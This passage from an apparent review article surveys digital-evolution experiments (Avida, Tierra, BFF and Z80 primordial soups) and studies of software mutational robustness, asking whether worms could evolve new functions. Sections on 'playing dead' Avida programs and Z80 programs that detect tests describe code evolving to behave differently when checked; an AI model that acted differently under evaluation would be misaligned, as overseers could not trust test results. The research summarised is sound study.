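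A program that performed a function sped up by a factor of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the minimum number of nand operations for that function. The factor was 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. Because the factors multiply, a program that performed all nine would run 2²⁵ times, or about 34 million times, as fast as an equally long program that performed none. The researchers then varied which functions earned this bonus:

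| Functions that earned extra time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with a bonus only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned extra time. Under the EQU-only rule, a program halfway to EQU ran no faster than one that had made no progress, so selection did not preserve partial progress. However, no particular simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 possible rules that left one or two of them unrewarded.

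Avida can save every ancestor, so Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful lineage mutation by mutation. They counted a step each time an offspring differed from its parent, and the logic function EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the beneficial steps added a logic function that the parent could not perform.

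At step 110, a mutation removed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the two easiest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had merely followed it, the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so in that genome the function depended on the earlier mutation.

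That program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and 26 more had arisen by mutation before EQU first worked. Many were there because they already did something useful, since 22 of the 35 were also necessary for the simpler functions that served as stepping stones to EQU.

Other populations evolved EQU by different paths. The first program to perform it appeared 51 to 721 steps after the ancestor, and in three of the 23 populations it depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

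The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. Their reply is a good defence of Darwin's account of complex organs, but the choice of function makes the result less informative about open networks, where nobody arranges for partial versions of an ability to be rewarded.

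EQU also does not count as an undesigned capability, because although nobody wrote the evolved versions, people selected for the function by rewarding it with a very large bonus. Without that bonus, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful.

Competition between different types of program seems to help. According to Discover magazine (2005), Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for each function, so that a function brought a smaller reward as more programs used it. EQU then evolved in every trial, in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected this was because several types now coexisted, which gave evolution more chances to succeed.

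### Parasites that drove complexity

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the larger rewards for harder functions. A host could get the resources it needed to reproduce by performing any one of the nine functions, and EQU brought no greater reward than the easiest. The researchers added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one function with it, and it took 80% of the host's processor time.

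EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Complexity also increased slightly in the populations without parasites. Zaman and colleagues compare this increase to a drunkard's walk, because hosts started with the simplest function and could not survive with less, so random change could only make them more complex.

A host could escape its parasites by switching to a function they did not have. But the parasites kept old functions as they gained new ones, and often performed four or five, so returning to an abandoned function offered little protection. Hosts had to move on to harder functions instead of cycling endlessly between two easy ones. When the researchers removed this population-wide memory of old functions by testing single hosts against single parasites for 50 rounds, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

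Hosts became most complex when their parasites could evolve in response to them. Some hosts instead faced a fixed mixture of parasites saved from the middle of an earlier run, and others faced a replay of the changes in an earlier parasite population. Both groups became less complex, though still more complex than hosts without parasites. Hosts that evolved with parasites also became better at evolving. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in them as in hosts without parasites.

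This experiment is closer to evolution without human direction than the 2003 one, because programs got no extra reward for complexity. But people still wrote the list of nine functions and introduced the parasites. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites. Complexity also levelled off. In runs where hosts and parasites started with EQU, average complexity fell and settled at about the level it reached in runs that started with the simplest function.

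Antivirus software resembles these parasites in that it can keep recognising old malware as it learns to recognise new kinds. But a parasite in Avida targets what a host does, so two programs with different code are equally vulnerable if they perform the same function. A worm can escape a scanner that looks for byte patterns by changing its code without changing what it does, so the scanner puts no pressure on it to evolve new functions. If the analogy holds, defences that detect behaviour would create more pressure for new functions than defences that detect code.

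### Programs that behaved differently under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes another Avida experiment. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand a high mutation rate without also evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

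Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then started rising again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the numbers in the normal environment varied. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The test deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so these programs could pass it and then replicate faster than their parents in the normal environment.

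Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the improvement but did not stop it, because programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing no faster than its parent during the test. If it passed, it could then perform the task in the normal environment. Ofria finally stopped the improvement by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, as it ran, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

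In Discover, Ofria described the programs as playing dead, but the result doesn't require any intention to deceive. The test deleted faster mutants that showed their speed, so those whose speed depended on the input left more offspring. Any control that deletes self-replicating code after a test similarly selects for copies that pass the test, which may still have the unwanted behaviour. Ofria's last method succeeded because it measured that behaviour in the setting where it needed to be prevented.

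This result fits the definition of an undesigned capability better than any other from Avida. The ancestor did not respond to the test this way, and Ofria was selecting against faster replication. But the evidence is weaker than for EQU, because the account does not include the number of runs in which programs behaved like this. The fixed inputs also made the test unusually easy for the programs to recognize at first.

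None of these programs could have spread beyond Avida. Richard Lenski told Discover that the platform acts as its own quarantine, because its organisms can exist only in its language: "They may be nasty predators from Mars, but they'd drop dead here." Ofria nevertheless expected harmful computer viruses to evolve some day. Both could be right, because such a virus would have to evolve in the machine code of real computers. Ray thought that code was too brittle for evolution. The virus would also need an ancestor that could already replicate. Tierra and Avida both started with a replicator written by a person, and *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) contrasts them with systems in which replication arises spontaneously.

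## Experiments in which replicators arise from random code

People have already released plenty of worms, so self-replicating code on open networks does not have to arise by chance. Experiments that start without a replicator are still useful because, when people write the ancestor, its descendants may owe some of their ability to evolve to its design. These experiments have no designed ancestor, and the method of copying can evolve too. They also bear on how to obtain a first individual that can reproduce, a problem that Soros and Stanley called hard.

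### Chance replicators in Avida

In *From Entropy to Information* (2015), Christoph Adami and Thomas LaBar report testing a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions and finding 58 different replicators. Avida's designers had written its ancestors by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce a replicator. Finding one particular program of that length would take about 50,000 years on a thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second. But many programs can replicate, and most of them don't need every instruction to be right.

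C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs with eight instructions and found that 914 could replicate. No program with seven instructions could. The odds that a random eight-instruction program replicates are therefore about one in 228 million, roughly the odds of getting six specific instructions by chance when each is drawn from Avida's set of 26. Avida makes replication easier by providing single instructions that copy an instruction, reserve memory for the offspring and divide, and all 914 replicators used these three.

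In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) asked whether replicators that arise by chance can also evolve, partly because computer viruses replicate but don't seem to evolve. They tested 170 chance replicators with 8, 15 or 30 instructions. About 97% at least doubled their fitness in 1,000 generations. All 58 replicators with 15 instructions evolved at least one new logic function in at least one of ten populations. A handwritten replicator of the same length did worst, evolving new functions in only one of ten populations.

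Whether a replicator evolves new functions also depends on how it copies itself. The 914 shortest replicators use two copying mechanisms, and C G and colleagues found that only replicators with one of them evolved new functions. When all 914 competed in the same population, one of three programs with the more evolvable mechanism founded the winning line in 131 of 200 runs. These programs won because they were the fittest at the start, so it was partly luck that the winners could also evolve new functions.

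### The primordial soup

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Unlike Avida, the system has no ready-made instructions for reproduction. In each round, or epoch, it pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it, and splits the result back into two. It doesn't score programs, add new ones or remove any. Programs change only when running code overwrites them or a random mutation alters a byte.

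Most of the experiments used BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the program, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. All other values do nothing. Since code and data share memory, a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. A replicator in this soup is a program that copies itself over its partner, so it spreads without anyone rewarding it.

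To detect a takeover, the researchers invented a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here *n* is the number of bytes in the soup. H is the Shannon entropy in bits per byte, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could output the whole soup. No method can compute K in general, so the researchers used the soup's compressed size instead.

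In a soup of random bytes, H is about 8 and compression saves nothing, so the score is about 0. If the soup fills with copies of one program that uses 64 different byte values equally often, H is 6, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. A high score therefore shows that something has been copied many times, but it is a poor measure of how sophisticated the copied program is.

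The researchers ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

A handwritten replicator that was present at the start took over within 128 epochs in about a fifth of runs. Random soups almost never had a takeover that early, so most of their replicators must have formed after the start. Replicators also formed without mutation, so the programs' rewriting of themselves and each other was enough to produce them.

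In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas concluded much more broadly that "life arises spontaneously whenever conditions permit". The conditions were an environment that can compute, a source of noise and enough time. He also gave a large role to symbiosis, in which simpler replicators merge into a more complex one. In one run, imperfect replicators overwrote each other for millions of interactions before a program that copied all 64 bytes suddenly appeared.

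### A simpler explanation

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the interactions between programs were necessary. Versari and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the 2024 paper. The measure used in that paper detected a replicator only after it had spread, so it could not distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover.

The new paper used a detector that tests programs one at a time. The detector runs a program with a random partner, takes the resulting copy, runs that with another random partner, and continues for five rounds. It repeats this process several times and counts how many bytes are consistently preserved. It classifies a program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved.

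With this detector, Knierim and colleagues could compare the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
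| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because a replicator has to copy each byte exactly 64 places along, into the matching position in its partner.

The soup did about six times better than uniform random sampling, so the interactions do help. They may help partly by changing which bytes are common, since random sampling with the soup's byte proportions also worked well. But generating half instructions and half other bytes worked better than either. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction in BFF is "not an unusually powerful search operator".

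Generating a new program changes all 64 bytes at once, while an interaction in the soup usually changes only 1% or 2% of them, so the researchers also tried mutating existing programs at similar rates. With a 1% chance of changing each byte, mutation needed 440 million programs to find a replicator when new byte values were chosen uniformly, and 19 million when they were chosen in the soup's proportions. Making half the new bytes instructions reduced this to 4.1 million, and adding the value 64 reduced it to 990,000. Random mutation could therefore outperform the soup even at this rate, but only when people who knew the language chose the proportions.

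Knierim and colleagues also tested the role of merging. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that built up more mergers than a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the strictest limits, but could not take over the soup. Even when the researchers banned copying altogether, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

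Merging is therefore not needed to produce the first replicator in BFF. It could still make replicators more complex later, but these experiments did not test that. Random mutation alone cannot produce a takeover, because programs that never interact cannot copy themselves over each other.

The simplest explanation for the 2024 result is that replicators are fairly common among BFF programs. The chance of finding one at random is one in 29 million, or about one in 256³·¹, which is close to the chance of guessing three bytes correctly.

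### Computing power is not enough

Rarity also helps explain why results differ so much between languages. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the programming language Forth in which a single one-byte instruction can copy itself into the partner program. Replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs.

By contrast, no replicators arose from random code in either of two versions of the language SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, this instruction can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write in the original version was 60 bytes long, so they designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. In both versions, a handwritten replicator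 often took over the soup when they added one.

If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only one random string in 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, would work. The true odds are better because some bytes can probably vary, but even a huge improvement could leave them too low for a replicator to be likely to appear. The researchers suspect that length matters but is not the only factor. The SUBLEQ soups could compute, had a source of noise and ran for a long time, so the conditions listed in Nautilus are not enough in practice.

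Replicators can at least exist in SUBLEQ. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that they cannot exist in some systems that are able to compute anything. The systems in their proof are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change according to the same local rule, like the grid in von Neumann's design. They counted a pattern as a replicator only if it is bounded, changes over time, and produces any number of copies that change in the same way.

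One automaton contains many simple computers, each with a head that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a row of cells. A single head can carry out any computation. But each head marks the cells it leaves, and it stops permanently if it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. Heads therefore cannot pass information to each other, use each other or build new heads, so no working computer can make another.

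A stronger kind of computing power does guarantee replicators. If an automaton can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension while keeping neighbouring cells near each other, it can simulate one that contains a replicator. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton, can compute anything but is not known to support this kind of self-replication, though Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does.

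One objection is that every general-purpose programming language allows quines, programs that print their own code. Cotler and colleagues reply that a quine copies a description of itself but not the machine that runs it. They make a similar point about the replicators in Tierra and BFF, because the surrounding system runs the copied code.

Worms also copy only their code, onto computers that people have already built. Existing worms show that networks can support replicators, so the proof casts no doubt on that. It does show that computing power alone doesn't guarantee that a system can support replicators. SUBLEQ shows that even when a system can support them, chance may never produce one.

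### Replicators that also solve problems

A replicator that only copies itself is of limited interest to a defender. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether replicators that arise from random code can also evolve to do other things. The experiments ran on machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor used in many home computers. The 2024 paper had already reported that replicators arise from random Z80 code.

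The population consisted of 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, divided into 32 niches. Each niche was a separate grid of 16,384 programs with its own polynomial to calculate. In the niche for n² + n, for example, a program given 3 should output 12. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs need loops of additions to calculate most of the harder polynomials.

The system first tests each program it selects on three random inputs between 0 and 15. A program that gets all three right has a 100% chance of interacting with a partner, less a deduction for running time, while one that fails has a 30% chance. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs, runs them and splits them again, as in BFF. The partner is a neighbour 95% of the time and a random program from the whole population the other 5%.

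Solving the task does not cause a program to be copied, so a program that solves it perfectly but cannot replicate will eventually be replaced by a neighbour that can. In Avida, by contrast, the reward for performing a function directly speeds up replication. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* also describes using tests to steer random programs towards useful functions, but in a simulated chemistry whose molecules are mathematical functions.

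Over a million epochs, replication and solutions to the tasks consistently evolved together. At first, though, the number of solved tasks fell as the earliest successful replicators spread and displaced programs that could solve them. These replicators were chains of instruction pairs, each of which wrote two bytes into the partner program. Copying 32 bytes took 16 pairs, which filled the whole program.

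More compact replicators later took over. They used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. One version needed only four bytes to replicate, which left the other 28 bytes free for calculation. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew.

The compact replicators also had greater mutational robustness, meaning that they still worked after a larger share of random changes. If only four of a program's 32 bytes matter for copying, seven out of eight random changes will miss them. Cicala and colleagues confirmed the advantage by putting each type through one, four and eight rounds of mutation and copying.

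Because of this robustness, the compact type won even without tasks, but it won much sooner with them. The researchers then disabled LDIR and two similar instructions. With tasks, programs evolved a loop around a fourth instruction, which copies one byte at a time. Without tasks, that change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Pressure to perform a function can therefore change how programs replicate. But the Z80's designers had already provided instructions for copying memory, so programs only had to evolve ways to use them.

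### Saving time during the test

The deduction for running time reduced a successful program's chance of interacting to

1 − C × k/512

where *k* is the average number of steps it took during the test and C sets the size of the penalty. With C at its usual value of 0.3, a program that took 256 steps would have an 85% chance. As Cicala and colleagues raised C from 0 to 0.7, the average number of steps fell, mostly because programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. The penalty did not change how often solutions evolved.

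In a minority of runs, programs behaved differently during tests. One of the processor's storage slots always held zero during an interaction, but during a test it held the input, which was non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible values. Some programs evolved to halt only if the slot was non-zero. Others used its value to skip copying during tests, which saved 32 to 46 steps.

Halting only during tests resembles the behavior of the Avida programs that evolved to act differently in Ofria's test environment. It is also closer to an undesigned capability than solving the polynomials was, because the researchers selected for correct answers and short running times, but not for telling a test from an interaction. The behavior became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

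### Why isolated populations failed

Programs solved the harder tasks only when niches could exchange them. When Cicala and colleagues stopped all pairing between niches, no program solved a task harder than a linear polynomial, such as 2n. When they drew 5% of pairings from the whole population, many runs solved quadratic tasks and a few solved cubic ones. When they raised that share to 50%, programs did worse on the harder tasks than they had at 5%.

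Small population size did not cause the isolated niches to fail. In another experiment, the researchers gave each task in turn the entire population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche. These populations still solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help either.

Populations in Avida likewise failed to evolve EQU when no simpler function earned a reward. In the polynomial experiment, the other niches provided the intermediate steps, because a program that evolved to solve an easier polynomial could spread into a niche with a harder one. The researchers traced the usual routes between niches, then gave a whole population a sequence of tasks based on one of these routes. That population solved more quadratic and cubic tasks than one that moved from n to n² to n³. But people chose all 32 tasks, including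 the easy ones that served as steps, and built the connections between the niches.

The most sobering result comes from a comparison in which the system copied programs itself, so they did not have to carry their own copying code. Across 2,000 runs of each version, the success rates were:

| Type of task | Programs copy themselves | System copies programs |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
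| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes than programs copied by outside software, but they solved fewer of the hard tasks. They had less room for calculation, and a mutation could damage their ability to replicate. Worms also have to carry the code that spreads them, so experiments in which outside software does the copying may overestimate how easily worms would gain new functions. The shortage of space would matter much less for a worm, which can be far longer than 32 bytes.

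The fixed length also violates Soros and Stanley's condition that a program's encoding should not limit its complexity. In a larger version with 64 niches, programs evolved to calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree, but every task was still a polynomial. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The Z80 results are evidence against the strongest version of Ray's view that real machine code is too brittle to evolve. However, the simulated Z80 tolerated errors better than a normal computer does. Joined programs had only 64 bytes of memory, and any address beyond the end wrapped around to a location inside it, so a random change could make a program write to the wrong place but never outside that memory. On a modern computer, the operating system usually stops a program that tries to write outside its own memory.

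## Tests on ordinary software and real networks

Ray and the developers of Avida designed languages in which programs could survive mutation, and the simulated Z80 also tolerated errors better than a normal computer does. Ordinary software has no such protection, so it may be much less likely to survive mutation. The measured share of random changes that programs survive ranges from below 1% to above a third, largely because researchers counted different things as survival.

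### Code that breaks easily

Ray blamed the brittleness of Redcode, the Core Wars language, on instructions that contain numbers. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, measured that brittleness by running a version of Redcode inside Avida, where a broken program could not overwrite its neighbours. More than 99.7% of mutations to executed code were harmful, and almost all the rest had no effect. No beneficial mutations appeared after the first 70 generations in any of the 100 runs, each of which lasted at least 2,000 generations.

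They also compared five versions of Avida's own language. At the end of each run, they took the most common program, tried every possible change to a single instruction, and counted the changes that left it replicating at least as fast as before. In a language with 28 instructions, a program of 100 instructions has 2,700 possible single-instruction changes. When the researchers replaced templates with jumps by numeric distances, the programs rarely changed length and adapted poorly, much like those in Redcode.

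The handwritten ancestor tolerated only 0.5% of changes, which the paper attributes to "clumsy human design". Its descendants evolved to tolerate more. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that up to 30% of mutations often became harmless at high mutation rates. According to *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, copying with errors itself favours this tolerance, because a program leaves more working offspring if its mutated offspring still work. A handwritten worm that tolerates few changes might therefore evolve to tolerate more, although the Redcode populations did not.

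In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) estimated that x86, the machine code of most desktop computers, tolerates changes to only "fractions of a percent of the code". They concluded that mutating such code was a nearly hopeless way to discover new functions. The estimate may be right, but they extrapolated it from the 2002 paper, which tested Redcode and variants of Avida's language but no x86 code.

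Iliopoulos and colleagues also wrote that, for a population to evolve well, 10% to 40% of mutations should ideally be neutral, neither helpful nor harmful. Avida's ancestor started far below that range and its descendants still gained new functions, so the range is favourable but not required at the start.

### Code that keeps working

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from direct tests on ordinary programs. They made random changes to 22 programs, including the web server lighttpd and the search tool grep. Each change copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces. They changed both source code, which programmers write, and assembly code, a readable form of machine code, in this case for Intel processors. A changed program survived if it passed its test suite, the set of checks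 developers use to see whether a program still works.

On average, 36.8% of the changed programs passed every test, and even the least robust program still passed after 21.2% of changes. The researchers changed only code that the tests actually ran, and counted variants with identical machine code as one. Otherwise, changes to unused code would have made the programs look more robust than they were.

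Poor tests could still have inflated the result, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with very different test suites:

| Programs | Tests per program | Changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 10, covering all the code | 26.7% |
| Four programs from a software-testing benchmark | 1,608 to 13,494 | 29.8% |
| Fourteen real-world programs | 5 to 360, often covering less than half the code | 43.7% |

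Weaker tests probably let more changes survive in the real-world programs, but more than a quarter of changes survived even where testing was thorough. The researchers also checked 35 surviving variants of a number-sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten had unimportant changes to internal values, and six did unnecessary calculations.

Harmless changes can also accumulate. The researchers started with a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, repeatedly mutated a population of 100 variants, and kept only those that passed the tests. After 250 rounds, every variant was 250 changes away from the original and still sorted correctly. The variants had become more robust, even in a version of the experiment where they could not grow longer than the original.

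### Why the figures differ

Schulte and colleagues tested whether a changed program still did its job, whereas Ofria and colleagues tested whether it still replicated at least as fast as its parent. A sorting program that does an unnecessary calculation still sorts, so it passes the first test, but in Avida the extra calculation slows a program's copying, and competing programs eventually replace it. The choice of test can matter more than the choice of program. When Schulte and colleagues required one sorting program only to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of changes passed, compared with about 27% under the full tests.

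Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted and swapped code that was already valid, while a mutation in Avida can replace an instruction with any other. They also made their changes before software tools turned the code into a finished program. Those tools recalculate the jump addresses each time, so an extra instruction does not send later jumps to the wrong place. Tierra's templates provide the same protection, but addresses are not recalculated after a random error in a finished program file.

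A worm on a real network falls somewhere between the two standards. Nobody runs a test suite on it, and a mutation that disabled its ability to erase disks, for example, would not stop it from spreading. It may also spend much of its time waiting for other machines to respond, so a few wasted instructions would matter much less than they do for a program in Avida. But unlike a sorting program, it has to copy itself without help.

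### Faults that never reach the output

Later work explains how a faulty program can still pass its tests. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) traced ten deliberate faults step by step through twelve test inputs. The tests missed five. Three of these had no effect with any of the test inputs. One, for example, made the program ignore capitalization when comparing session names, but no names in the tests differed only in capitalization. The other two changed the program's internal values but not the outputs that the tests checked.

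Internal errors can also disappear before they reach the output. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten large formulas for calculating the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Langdon replaced intermediate results with random numbers, one at a time, and found that 99.7% of the test outputs did not change. This happens because computing usually discards information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so a later step that receives only the 8 gives the same result for either pair. Multiplying by zero erases any error in the other number.

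In these formulas, the chance that an error survived fell exponentially with the number of operations between it and the output. Langdon argues that software in general is robust for this reason. The formulas were an extreme case, though, because most had grown to tens of thousands of operations over 1,000 generations without a size limit. In the smallest formula, with 771 operations, about 7.5% of the disruptions changed an output, compared with 0.03% in one of the larger ones.

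In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) found, by contrast, that small changes to ordinary software often had effects that its tests missed. They made 43,577 such changes to ten open-source Java projects and analysed 1.1 million test runs. In 64.3% to 94.1% of runs, depending on the project, the change altered internal values or made the changed piece of code end abnormally. The effects reached the test code in 84.9% to 92.6% of those cases, but many tests still passed because they did not check the altered values. In the jline-reader project, altered values or errors reached the test code in about three-quarters of runs, but only 22% of runs failed. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024), which also studied ten Java programs, likewise describes changes that reach a test but go unnoticed because the test does not check for them.

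If an error disappears before it affects the program's output, selection cannot act on it, though the altered code may matter after a later mutation. When a mutation instead changes behaviour that no test checks, the variant already behaves differently. Du and colleagues estimate that closer checks during the existing tests could have caught 51.8% of the surviving changes on average. Mutational robustness measured with test suites therefore partly reflects what developers chose not to check, and some variants that pass the tests would fail in use.

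### The error threshold

A program can tolerate many individual changes and still fail to evolve if its copies contain too many at once. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit, called the error threshold, for self-copying molecules in the 1970s. Suppose that copying goes wrong with probability u at each instruction, and that a program has L instructions. The probability of a perfect copy is

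Q = (1 − u)^L

Now suppose a variant makes s copies for every copy its rivals make, and that any error destroys this advantage. Only a fraction Q of its copies keep the advantage, so the variant persists only if

sQ > 1

Tierra's ancestor had 80 instructions. If one instruction in 100 goes wrong, Q is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45, so a variant of that length has to make more than 2.2 times as many copies as its rivals to persist. Longer programs need much more accurate copying:

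| Instructions (L) | Error rate per instruction (u) | Copies with at least one error | Advantage needed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 100 | 55% | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Practically all | About 3 × 10⁴³⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | Barely above 1 |

At an error rate of one in 100, a program of 100,000 instructions could not survive, however large its advantage. The same effect may have killed off the Tierra populations whose programs had grown much longer.

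If 36.8% of errors were harmless, as in the tests by Schulte and colleagues, this mutational robustness would raise the error rate a long program can tolerate by only about 60%. Making the program ten times longer lowers that rate by 90%. With the same robustness, the 80-instruction variant would need an advantage of only about 1.7, but the 100,000-instruction program would still need one of about 10²⁷⁵.

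Real networks have the opposite problem because they introduce too few errors. Computers check transmitted data for damage and request it again if the check fails, and disks correct many of their own errors. The table's error rate of one in a trillion is an illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, a worm of 100,000 instructions would produce one altered copy in every 10 million, and many altered copies would not work. The chance of a new error in a particular copy and another in the next copy made from it would be about one in 100 trillion.

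This is a serious obstacle for any function that takes several steps. The lineage that evolved EQU in Avida passed through 110 earlier changes. Accidental changes to real malware occur, but copying errors this rare could hardly produce such a sequence. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, described viruses and worms as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution".

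### Tierra on a network

Tierra's software supplied the mutations, so Ray's network version did not depend on accidental copying errors. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) planned a "very large, complex and inter-connected region of cyberspace" where digital organisms could evolve freely. He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (Ray, 1996) described the aim of persuading thousands of people to run the software on their own computers.

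As in the original Tierra, the main safeguard was that the organisms could run only on a virtual computer. According to *Containment*, a section of the proposal, they could move freely between participating computers, but only within a virtual network that the Tierra software created. The organisms therefore never encountered the software and defences that a worm meets on the internet.

The network did provide a more varied environment. Ray explains in *Evolution of Complexity* that the program ran in the background and stopped whenever the computer's owner was using it. The processor time that organisms competed for therefore varied by machine and by hour. An organism that moved to a machine where the program had stopped was lost, so organisms benefited from choosing machines well.

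The network ancestor was much more elaborate than the original. It ran ten threads, sequences of instructions that a program carries out at the same time, and Ray compared them to the cells of an animal. Two cells reproduced the program, each copying half of it. The other eight each gathered data on a different machine, and together they chose the best machine for the offspring. The ancestor therefore started with two types of cell and the ability to sense conditions and move between machines. Ray wanted to see whether evolution would add more types of cell.

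At first, organisms lost abilities instead of gaining them. *Non-functional Sensory System*, an account of the project's results, reports that the descendants evolved to have more cells, all of one type. In a typical example, the organism had lost the genes for sensing and for producing different cell types, and it used only 125 of its 4,352 bytes.

The results were better with a functional sensory system. Ray (1998) reported that in several cases genes had been duplicated, with the reproductive cells using one copy and the sensory cells the other. The two copies then gradually diverged in structure and function, a process that biologists consider important in the evolution of complex organisms. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) described various evolved methods for finding processor time on the network. In some organisms, the sensory work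 had split between two groups of cells, which raised the number of cell types from two to three.

The organisms thus inherited most of their notable abilities rather than evolving them. Ray (1998) defended this starting point, arguing that it is probably best to show that a system can support a property before studying how the property arises. The third cell type did evolve, and Ray saw it as a first sign of the kind of complexity increase behind the Cambrian explosion. But it divided up a job that the ancestor already did, so it is weaker evidence for a new function than the original Tierra's hyper-parasites, which took over other programs' processors.

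Why the project ended is not well documented. When planning it, Ray foresaw that contributors might have to reinstall the software after each redesign and "would likely tire of the chore". He expected long-term support to depend on people's faith in evolution until useful organisms appeared. The published results did not come close to a Cambrian explosion, and Ray conceded in *Evolution of Complexity* that no evidence yet showed whether digital evolution could approach the power of biological evolution.

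### What random changes have added to real programs

Random changes have sometimes improved ordinary software. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a separate test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed its original tests, without using the new tests to choose them. Of the 55,000 variants, 207 fixed at least one planted bug. Together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, across eight of the programs. Most fixes left the faulty line unchanged and altered other code so that the bug no longer had any effect.

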